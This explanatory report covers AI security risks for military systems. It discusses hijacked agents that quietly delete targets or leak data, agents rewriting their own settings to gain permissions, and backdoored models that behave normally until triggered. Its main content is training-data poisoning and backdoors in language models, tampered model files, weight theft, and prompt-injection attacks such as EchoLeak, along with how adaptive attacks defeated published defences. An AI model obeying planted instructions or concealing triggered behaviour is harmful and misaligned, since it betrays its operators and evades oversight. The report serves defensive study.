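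That is also why ordinary accuracy tests miss it. If such stripes occur naturally in one picture in a million, a test set of 10,000 pictures has about a 1 per cent chance of containing even one. If the model gets that one wrong, its measured accuracy falls by a hundredth of a percentage point.

The attacker chooses the trigger before training, so it can be a bold shape as wide as the roof. Such a shape might work at ranges where the fine detail of an optimised patch blurs away.

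### Why 250 documents were enough

Earlier research on poisoning language models assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. That would make large models fairly safe, because even a small share of their training data is an enormous amount of text to plant. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

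Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model, but some of the smaller models got half or twice as much. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. Each contained up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 tokens of random gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense.

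An attack counted as successful if perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed, but with 250, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model was no harder to corrupt than the smallest, although it had read over 20 times as much clean text and the poison made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training tokens.

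A second experiment tested an attack closer to what an enemy would want. The researchers fine-tuned an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on data that taught it to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the attack succeeded, even when they raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and its scores on standard ability tests hardly changed, so a buyer who ran only those tests would have passed the model.

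Getting 250 documents into a web-scale training set looks feasible. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text as it appears in training data. The attacker would make the edits just before a scheduled snapshot, which would preserve them even if a volunteer later reverted them.

It is much less clear whether such a backdoor would survive in the finished product. Developers train a model much further before release, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would last through a realistic version of that training. When they continued training on clean text, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened. They describe earlier findings on persistence as inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors that made models produce gibberish persisted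 through two common kinds of further training, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), found that backdoors persisted better in larger models, but they had not planted theirs during the initial training.

The behaviours tested were also simple. An assistant that leaves one army's air defences out of its summaries has to recognise a subject and act selectively, and the experiments do not show how many poisoned documents that would take. They do show that poisoned documents can remain harmful even in a large training set. A military that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand of its own examples should worry about who writes and labels them, since a few hundred bad ones may be enough to corrupt the model.

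### Looking for a trigger nobody has described

Souly and colleagues point out that defenders have one advantage, because the attacker must choose the poisoned data first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

A classic way to detect a backdoor in an image model is to reconstruct its trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) takes each label in turn and searches for the smallest patch that would make the model assign that label to almost any picture. A label without a backdoor usually needs a large patch, so if one label needs only a few pixels in a corner, someone has probably trained a backdoor into the model. The method works less well when the trigger is large or spread out, such as a slight tint over the whole picture, because it searches for a small patch.

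Text is harder to search because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token phrases. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner that shortens the search. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the right prompts can extract fragments of them. The scanner tries these fragments as possible triggers and looks for unusual patterns in the model's outputs and internal attention. It works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour, but it needs the weights, so a military that rents a closed model depends on the supplier to run the scan. It also works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, so the air-defence example would be a harder case.

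Another approach is to monitor the model's internal state while it runs. Researchers at Anthropic reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) that a simple classifier, or probe, could tell with high accuracy when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. However, researchers had planted those backdoors themselves, using one kind of training, and an attacker who expected such a probe might train the model to evade it. Defences against adversarial examples have repeatedly failed when attackers adapted to them.

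Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find by querying the model. The trigger works like a secret key, and finding it by trial would be as hard as forging a digital signature. Most real attackers will use cruder methods, which scanners may catch, so scans are still worth running. But a clean scan is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor if a capable state was involved in training it.

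### Files, packages and compression

Attackers can hide malicious code in a model file, regardless of what the model learned. Many developers save models in Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding the saved object. One of these instructions can call any function on the computer, so opening the file can run the attacker's program before the model processes any pictures. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, in early 2024, and that others using the same weakness were still appearing a year later.

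Hugging Face's safetensors format is safer because it stores numbers and their labels and contains nothing to execute. Keras, a common AI library, added a safe loading mode, but according to Smith and Ingram it still loads files from older versions in the old, vulnerable way. An attacker can therefore get around the safe mode by labelling a new malicious file as an old one.

Attackers can also use software packages to compromise AI systems. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package named torchtriton to the public Python index. PyTorch, one of the two most widely used AI frameworks, relied on a package of the same name from its own index, but the standard installer gave priority to the public one. Developers who installed PyTorch's test version at that time got the malicious package, which collected usernames, system settings and files from their home directories and sent them out.

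A military network with no route to the internet would have stopped the stolen files from leaving. Isolation does less against a package meant to change a model's answers, because staff bring it onto the network with the next update.

An attacker can hide bad behaviour in a model so that it appears only after the model is compressed, and a careful tester can miss it. To fit a model on a drone, engineers round its weights to fewer possible values. If they round to the nearest 0.1, for instance, then 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Egashira and colleagues (2024), whose work Smith and Ingram cite, used this rounding to hide bad behaviour in language models. They trained a model to misbehave, then retrained it to behave well while keeping each weight inside the range that rounds to the same value as before. The full-size model passes its tests, but compressing it brings the bad behaviour back.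 Other researchers have done the same with object detectors. Testing the compressed model that will fly is, in principle, a simple defence.

### Flawed servers and stolen weights

A command-post assistant usually runs on an inference server, a program that accepts requests over a network, passes them to the model and returns the answers. In August 2025 the security firm Wiz described a chain of flaws in Triton, Nvidia's widely used inference server. An attacker without a password could send an oversized request and get back an error message containing the name of a private region of the server's memory. The attacker could then give that name to a feature that lets clients share memory with the server, and use the resulting access to run commands. Nvidia released a fix.

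Later that year Oligo Security found that several popular serving programs unpacked network messages with pickle, the format used in the malicious model files. Developers had copied the unsafe code from one project to another. Both flaws were ordinary programming mistakes that security engineers have understood for decades. Developers had written the affected software quickly for a new market.

An attacker who controls the server can read every question, change every answer and copy the weights. Having the weights turns a black-box attacker into a white-box one. Larger models take longer to copy. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each fills 140 gigabytes, which takes about 19 minutes to copy over a link of one gigabit per second. If the network limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, the copy takes 39 hours, which gives defenders time to notice. A drone's detector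 might have only 25 million one-byte weights, which would take 25 seconds to copy at the slower speed. An enemy that recovers a crashed drone may be able to copy the weights without using the network.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from bribing staff to compromising hardware. An attacker can also try to reconstruct a model from its answers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used this approach to recover the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than 20 dollars. They did not recover the other layers, so breaking in remains the more complete way to steal a large model.

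### What signatures and records can prove

To sign a model file, the developer computes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, and signs it with a private key. Changing even one weight changes the hash. The drone's computer checks the signature with the matching public key before loading the model. A valid signature shows that the file is the one signed with that key, but not whether the training data was clean, whether someone had stolen the key, or whether a fault or an attacker changed the weights in memory after loading.

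Checking hashes would have stopped the torchtriton attack, because an installer with the genuine package's hash would have rejected the fake one. Smith and Ingram recommend verifying all pre-trained models with checksums or signatures and testing them in isolation first.

A provenance record is a signed statement of which source code, data and build machine produced a file. In December 2024, attackers slipped a cryptocurrency miner into two releases of Ultralytics, a popular package for training object detectors, by tampering with the project's automated build. The project's own build system produced the bad releases, so their provenance records were genuine, but the records helped investigators work out where the malicious code had entered. For a poisoned model, a record might accurately identify the web snapshot the developer used, even though that snapshot contained the 250 poisoned documents.

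A component list, or software bill of materials, is an inventory of the libraries and versions inside a product, and newer forms also cover models and data sets. When someone finds a flaw in an image decoder, a maintenance unit can search the lists to find every drone that has it. The list doesn't help with undiscovered flaws, and it includes a model with billions of weights as a single item. All three tools make silent substitution harder and make cleanup after an attack possible, but a buyer can't use them to find out how the model behaves.

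### The Army's warning about its new command network

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's new software platform for connecting soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Stone reported for Reuters that the defence company Anduril won $100 million to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. Anduril had a version working in a field test eight weeks after the award (BNN Bloomberg, 2025).

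On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the Army's NGC2 prototype, signed a memo on its security. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, which first reported the memo in Breaking Defense, quotes its finding of "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance". Chiulli wrote that the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. He wrote that the system should be treated as "very high risk" because an adversary was likely to gain "persistent undetectable access". Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’* reports that any authorised user could reach all the data, the platform kept no log of activity, and several outside companies' applications had serious flaws.

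Anduril called the memo's findings "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said that no vulnerabilities had been found in its platform, according to a Reuters account carried by The Sunday Guardian. Palantir's reply covered only the platform, while the memo rated the platform together with the applications it hosted. Leo Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, described the memo as part of normal vulnerability triage. According to Particle.news, he said the Army had resolved most of the problems within days or weeks and that one application still needed work.

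Garciga has a point, since an authorising official is supposed to find faults in a prototype, and finding them before a war means the process is working. But the missing logs matter more than a quick fix suggests. Without a record of activity, nobody can later establish whether an intruder copied or replaced a model, so the absence of known incidents during that period is weak evidence that none occurred.

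The Army has since expanded the platform well beyond the prototype. In June 2026 it picked Anduril to lead the platform's common data layer under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. By August the platform had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Officials told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before use, that scanning continues afterwards, and that they had kept out vendors who could not meet the security requirements. During recent testing, monitoring software detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators examined it.

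That is an improvement over a platform with no activity log. One quarantine shows that the monitors can catch something unusual, but not how often they miss an attack. These public accounts of the repairs also come from the Army and its contractors.

### More flaws, found faster

*Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence, said in September 2026 that the number of zero-day vulnerabilities had multiplied "by a factor of ten, a changed order of magnitude". Attackers can exploit zero-days before the software's maker has a fix, and the figure is for these rather than for known vulnerabilities in general. The article gives no starting date, count or source for the figure, and the quotation itself doesn't name AI as the cause.

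He did say that AI now lets an attacker chain together several flaws that look insignificant, whereas defenders used to concentrate on critical ones. One flaw might reveal a username, another might let that user upload a file, and a third might run it. A maintenance team that fixes only the flaws with the highest severity scores would leave all three open.

The general claim that AI finds flaws quickly is better supported than the number. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities in almost all the software the company tried, including major cryptographic libraries. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, counts Mythos among the "cyber weapons" that AI companies are releasing (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*).

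Finding an old flaw doesn't make the software any worse, and defenders can use the same tools. Anthropic argues that attackers may benefit in the short term but defenders will in the long term, as happened with fuzzers, which feed software random inputs until it crashes. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it sells the tools in question, but the history of fuzzing supports it.

The argument's weak point for the military is patching. The average number of open flaws equals the rate at which attackers learn of new ones times the average wait for a patch. With two new flaws a month and a six-week wait, a system averages three open flaws. With twenty a month and the same wait, it averages thirty, and getting back to three means patching in four or five days. Stanton himself said the Pentagon had spent three decades postponing maintenance on its networks. He also would not accept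 an AI agent changing network settings if its operators did not understand the change, because the change might cut off troops in contact with the enemy. Both concerns are reasonable, but the first calls for faster changes and addressing the second may slow them down.

Patching the network also leaves some routes open. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, covering fiscal 2023, reported that "relatively simple" cyber attacks by radio, in which the signal carries malicious data into the receiving equipment, had caused critical mission disruptions. The office was also concerned about attacks on data buses, the shared wiring that links sensors, computers and controls in a vehicle or aircraft. An AI model that takes its position or speed from such a bus will use any false values that arrive there. The public text doesn't name the affected systems or separate live attacks from effects that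 testers simulated, and in 2023 the office was still preparing its methods for assessing AI. The finding is three years old and is best read as a warning about a route into the host that ordinary network scans don't cover.

### What the proofs of October 2026 cover

The best reply to these concerns is that engineers no longer have to find flaws one at a time. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, whereas such proofs used to take experts years.

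The starting point was OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing important open-source software. Each fuzz test is a small program that hands an input to part of a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic restated existing fuzz tests as claims about the compiled programs, of the form

for every input x smaller than 64 megabytes, the program exits normally on x.

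"Normally" means without a crash, a memory-safety error (such as writing past the end of a buffer) or a failed internal check. Claude proved the claim for 239 of the tests and failed on some others. The Rocq kernel, a small, trusted program, checked the proofs. A fuzzer might try billions of inputs, while the proof covers every possible input, of which there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to a Russian-language account, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and the work found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading structured documents.

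Proving that code is memory-safe removes a large class of attacks on it. Microsoft reported in 2019 that about 70 per cent of the security flaws it fixed each year were memory-safety errors. A drone has to decode images and messages from outside, and a decoder that no input can corrupt denies attackers one of the most useful ways into its computer.

The guarantee covers only the parts of each library that those tests reach. The programs are single-threaded, include all their code in one file, have a fixed amount of memory and run on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. The guarantee does not cover multithreading, code loaded from separate files, misbehaving hardware or the graphics processors that run most neural networks. Many military computers use x86 or Arm chips, and compiling a library for either one produces a different program that needs its own proof. Work to fill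 this gap has begun. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof for a complete x86 Linux program, which the two companies believe to be the first of its kind.

A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (Anthropic, 2026) deals with software that breaks the unwritten rules of how it should work, and notes that such bugs rarely set off the failures automated tools look for. For example, an access check that lets every user read every file runs without an error. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification, and that as proofs have become easier to produce, the difficulty has moved to writing the right specification. Nobody has a full specification for a detector, because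 nobody can define mathematically what every truck looks like. Software proved to meet its own specification will still load a backdoored model without an error, because it handles the model only as a file of numbers.

Verification can still limit the damage when a component fails. In a DARPA programme, engineers rebuilt the mission computer of an uncrewed Boeing helicopter around seL4, a small operating-system core with a machine-checked proof of correctness. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) reports that a red team that already controlled one compartment of the computer could not break out into the rest. A compromised detector in such a compartment could not take over the flight controls, but it could still send false tracks to the operator because it is designed to send tracks.

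The Army memo's main complaints were about who could see which data and whether actions were being logged. A proof that the software cannot crash would have addressed neither. Engineers could prove that a platform enforces access rules and records every action, but the Army would first have to decide on those rules and write them down.

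## Attacks on language models and agents through the text they read

An assistant running on proven software with untampered weights can still carry out an enemy's instructions if they appear in a document it processes. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In a direct injection, the user types the hostile text. In an indirect injection, someone plants it in a web page, email or report that software later feeds to the model. Indirect injection matters more in a command post, because the officer at the keyboard is usually loyal but some of the people who write the reports are not.

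### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Database engineers once had a similar problem. If a website pasted a visitor's text into a database command, the database could execute that text. Engineers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text only as data.

A language model has no such separation. It receives the standing instructions s, the officer's question q and the retrieved reports d as one sequence of tokens, and computes

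P(next token | s, q, d)

for every token in its vocabulary. All the tokens pass through the same weights, and any of them can influence the next one. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give priority to the standing instructions. This makes the model less likely to follow a command in d, but nothing in the calculation forces that probability to zero for every possible wording.

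Legitimate tasks can also require a model to follow instructions in the documents it retrieves. For example, an officer may ask for a summary in the format set by a brigade order, which is one of the retrieved documents. A model that ignored every command in a document would fail at this task. Whether it should follow a command depends on who wrote it and what the officer wants, and the model often can't tell either from the text alone.

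### From a planted report to a tool call

Suppose an enemy knows that the other side intercepts and transcribes its radio traffic, and expects that side's staff to ask about a particular bridge. The enemy broadcasts ordinary chatter about the bridge, along with a passage written for an AI system. The other side then adds the transcript to its database like any other.

The search component represents the meaning of each report and of the officer's question as lists of numbers, then picks, say, the ten reports whose numbers are closest to the question's. The enemy doesn't need to know the exact question, because a message that mentions the bridge, the river and the vehicles crossing it will be close to many questions about them.

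The software then places the transcript in the model's input beside nine genuine reports. The hostile passage can look harmless. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) includes several examples in which the text was worded as an administrative rule that required the model to complete the attacker's task before going ahead with the user's request.

If the attack works, the model's next output is a tool call that, for example, deletes an entry from the draft target list. The software checks that the call has the right format and that the officer's account may edit the list. Both checks pass because the assistant is using the officer's permissions. The software executes the call, and the model then writes an accurate answer about the bridge, so the officer has no reason to suspect anything.

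Attackers have achieved this kind of concealment against leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and the British and American government testing institutes. In the competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, trying to hijack an agent without the user noticing, and at least one attack succeeded against each model (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

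### EchoLeak

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. The attack began with an email to an employee. Its instructions were worded as if for the employee rather than an AI, so Microsoft's injection filter let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the search component added the email to the model's input. The instructions led the model to put confidential information into the web address of an image. The employee's browser fetched the image automatically, sending the information to the attacker through a Microsoft service that the page's security rules trusted.

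EchoLeak worked if the victim used Copilot for ordinary work while the email was in their mailbox, even if they never opened it or clicked a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that it had affected no customers, so the attack was demonstrated against a real product but is not known to have been used to steal data.

In *The Summer of Johann*, a survey of flaws that the researcher Johann Rehberger found in commercial AI products, Willison counts dozens of earlier systems that were vulnerable to the same image trick. He adds that any tool that can make a web request can leak data, and that a list of approved domains may not help if an attacker can rent a server under one of them.

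A network with no route to the internet would have prevented the data from leaving, as it would have with the malicious torchtriton package. But it would not stop an attack meant to remove a battalion from a summary or a target from a list.

### How tools, memory and delegation enlarge the damage

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take several steps towards a goal. A model without tools that follows a planted instruction gives a bad answer, but an agent can also act on the instruction, and one action can make others possible. Several of the attacks Willison describes made an agent use its file-writing permission to change its own settings, which then allowed it to run more dangerous commands. Even a command-post assistant that can edit only its working notes is vulnerable to this kind of attack if those notes include its standing instructions.

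An attack can persist through an agent's memory, which is usually text that the software saves and adds to later inputs. In 2024, Rehberger showed that a malicious web page could plant a false memory in ChatGPT, which could then make the app send later conversations to an attacker. For the assistant, a planted note that one brigade's reports are unreliable could distort every answer until somebody deleted it. At 50 questions a day, a note that stayed in memory for ten days would be in the input for 500 answers.

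Dividing work among agents hides where a claim came from. Suppose one agent summarizes radio intercepts, a second combines those summaries with drone reports, and a third drafts options for the commander. If a passage planted in the intercepts leads the first agent to write that two sources confirm a withdrawal, the second receives that sentence from a trusted part of the system, without the intercept transcript. A filter that looks for hostile instructions will miss the sentence because it is a false statement and contains no instruction.

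Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, add that delegation between agents speeds up the work, so a failure affects commanders' view of the situation sooner. This matters for the Pentagon's Agent Network, a programme announced in June 2026 in which agents will scan intelligence and present commanders with options.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

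Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences. Ten dealt with prompt injection and the other two mainly with jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get round a model's limits. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve, usually against a fixed list of known attacks.

The researchers designed their attacks around each defence. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed hostile texts, scored how well each one worked, and used the best to propose better ones. In one version, a language model rewrote the most promising texts. Another used reinforcement learning to train a model to write attacks. A third used gradients, as in the attacks on image models, but was less reliable because words, unlike pixel values, cannot change by small amounts. The researchers also ran an online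 competition with more than 500 human attackers.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Result of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that emphasise the trusted text or task | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% success against the first two, 98% against RPO |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | Success in every case tested, 96%, and 100% |
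| A separate model that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% against the first three, 71% against PIGuard |
| A check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task, and 95% success |

The MELON defence runs the agent twice, once normally and once with a harmless request to summarise the same documents. If both runs produce the same tool call, the documents probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. The automated attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time without using any details of this design. With those details, it generated hostile texts that included an exception for summaries. The second run then no longer produced the same tool call, and the success rate rose to 95 per cent.

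On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. Testing a defence only against automated attacks therefore leaves out the strongest ones.

Nasr and colleagues tested under conditions that favored the attacker, including ample computing power and, against detectors, access to the detector's confidence score after each attempt. An enemy would not see these scores on a closed military network, but might get them from a commercial copy of the same detector. The researchers also think detectors are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

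A newer result is more encouraging. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, trained two models against a simulated attacker that was rewarded for producing varied attacks. None of six adaptive attacks then succeeded more than 10 per cent of the time, and the average success rates for the two models were 2.92 and 3.75 per cent. This fits the experience with image models, where training helped only if developers kept generating new attacks during training. But the researchers tested their own defence, and all six attacks were black-box.

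### Many tries at a small chance

A low success rate can still be dangerous if the attacker can try often. If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.5 per cent and 200 attempts, this is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on the first attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within a hundred. The formula predicts 38 per cent within ten and 99 per cent within a hundred. The gap is probably because attacks almost always fail on some tasks and often succeed on others, so extra attempts on the harder tasks add little. The formula can also underestimate an attacker's success, because an attacker who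 sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one.

An attack attempt occurs each time a command post's assistant processes a hostile text. If 200 officers ask about the bridge, one planted transcript could result in 200 attempts. These attempts would be far from independent, since the same text tends to have the same effect on the same model, though each officer's question and accompanying reports would differ a little.

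Repeated attempts also give defenders more chances to notice. If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of working and a 2 per cent chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out, the chance of succeeding before they notice is at most 0.5 / (0.5 + 2), or 20 per cent, however long the attacker continues. This protection depends on defenders keeping and checking records, and the Army's early NGC2 prototype kept no log of activity.

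### How far the models had improved by late 2026

The best models became much harder to hijack during 2026. In February, VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen without added safeguards. A single attack worked 17.8 per cent of the time, and the figure rose to 78.6 per cent after 200 attempts. In a similar test in Anthropic's September system card for Claude Fable 5.1, only 2 of 2,800 attempts worked. They came from 2 of the 14 scenarios, so the comparable figure after 200 attempts is 14 per cent. The drop is large, though Anthropic may have changed the scenarios between the two tests.

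Fable 5.1 also did well on a fixed set of 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its public competitions. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, 9.2 per cent, and most were between 24 and 53 per cent. The difference matters to the Pentagon because it has replaced Claude in Maven with other companies' models. OpenAI describes its newer GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the earlier model failed on 3.77 per cent of indirect attacks and about 0.05 per cent of direct ones in OpenAI's own tests.

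The results were much worse against a stronger attacker. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, 56.87 per cent of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic then added probes, which inspect the text that tools return before the model acts on it. The probes cut the success rate to 12.80 per cent, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios. Anthropic calls these conditions highly permissive, because real attackers rarely know the exact task or get hundreds of tries. An intelligence service that can buy similar software and practise on it would have some of the same advantages.

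In the stronger test (without probes), all the successful attacks went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system passes a request to that model when a safety filter flags it as possibly involving hacking, which happened with about 64 per cent of requests here. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This suggests that the newer model is far more robust, although the filter may have passed the more dangerous requests to the older one. A customer who relied on results for Fable 5.1 alone would have badly underestimated how vulnerable the whole system was.

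The most capable models are not always the safest. In that test, attacks without probes succeeded 90.93 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5 but 19.47 per cent against the less capable Claude Sonnet 5. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that ran 41,824 attacks on 19 models from several companies, also found that greater capability did not by itself make models robust. Models rarely refused the planted instructions openly, so users would seldom have been warned. Safety filters designed for chat conversations also worked poorly on instructions hidden in files and tool results.

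### Limiting what hostile text can trigger

Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes follow hostile text, and to design the surrounding software to limit the harm when it does. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents the best-known example, CaMeL. It would handle the question about the bridge as follows.

1. A first model receives only the officer's question, not the reports. It writes a short program, such as: search for reports on the bridge, extract the number of vehicles from each, and display the numbers.
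2. A second model, which has no tools, processes each report and returns the number. A hostile passage can make this number wrong, but cannot add a step to the program.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every value with its source and with who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against fixed rules. One rule might be that no value from an intercept can change the target list unless an officer approves.

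The planted instruction to delete a target fails at the second step because the model that processes it cannot call tools. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so rewording the instruction doesn't help the attacker.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks such as handling email and making payments, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. CaMeL has most difficulty when the next step depends on what a document contains, as when a user asks the agent to do whatever an email requests. Military staffs work from written orders, so their task completion rate might fall by more than seven percentage points.

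A lighter design leaves the model in control but has ordinary software check each tool call against a policy. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one such system, Progent, on three simulated applications. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack written to get round it did no better. That was a single handmade attack, but *AutoDojo* (2026) reached a similar result with an automated attacker that adapts to each defence. Five defences had almost completely stopped a fixed set of attacks on a small OpenAI model, but the adaptive attacker got through all of them except Progent. The detector PIGuard went from blocking every attack to letting 28 per cent through.

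These designs are weaker against false information. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks that give an agent a new goal with attacks that lead it to pursue the right goal wrongly, for example by misinforming it about the current situation. In many attacks of the second kind, the agent uses its normal tools but passes them the wrong values. A defence that checked which tools the agent used only reduced the attack success rate from 17.0 to 15.4 per cent. Another defence, which finds and removes injected text, reduced the success rate of attacks on the goal to 2.4 per cent, but attacks that misrepresented the current situation still succeeded 12.1 per cent of the time.

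Such an attack on the assistant might use a report that gives the wrong grid reference for an air-defence battery. When the officer asks the assistant to add the battery to the draft list, it enters the wrong coordinates. CaMeL's labels would show that the coordinates came from outside, and a rule could require an officer to approve them. However, most coordinates in an intelligence database come from outside, so officers would have to approve so many that they would soon do it out of habit.

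Defences by design therefore have the best evidence of working against unauthorised actions, and a military could require them now for any agent that can change a target list or send an order. False reports are an older problem, and the remedy is still to check one source against another. Checking is harder if an assistant merges ten reports into one paragraph without showing which report each fact came from.

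### Agents that defend the Army's networks

The US Army is also building agents to defend its own networks. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) describes Project Griffin, a pilot programme for agents that will take in data from the Army's network sensors and automatically act against intruders. The argument for using agents is speed, because the sensors produce more data than human analysts can follow and attackers increasingly use AI.

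Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, told companies in August 2026 that the Army needed help to avoid increasing its attack surface. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," he said. His concern is justified because a network's records contain text that intruders write, such as the usernames they enter when trying to log in and the names of files they send. If a language model processes those records, even a failed login can deliver an instruction to it through the username.

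Researchers have hijacked security agents in a similar way. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, describes an attack on agents that checked untrusted code for security problems. Instructions in the code turned the agents against the users they were supposed to protect. The security blog infosecge reports that a related attack in 2026 worked on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Anthropic had already warned that its code-review tool was "not hardened against prompt injection".

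The Army's requirements address part of the problem. The system must keep a complete record of its actions, let administrators set how confident it has to be before it responds, and include an "undo" function and a kill switch that can stop pending actions within seconds. These controls limit the damage once somebody notices an error. They would help less if an intruder got the agent to ignore an intrusion, because there would be no action to stop or reverse.

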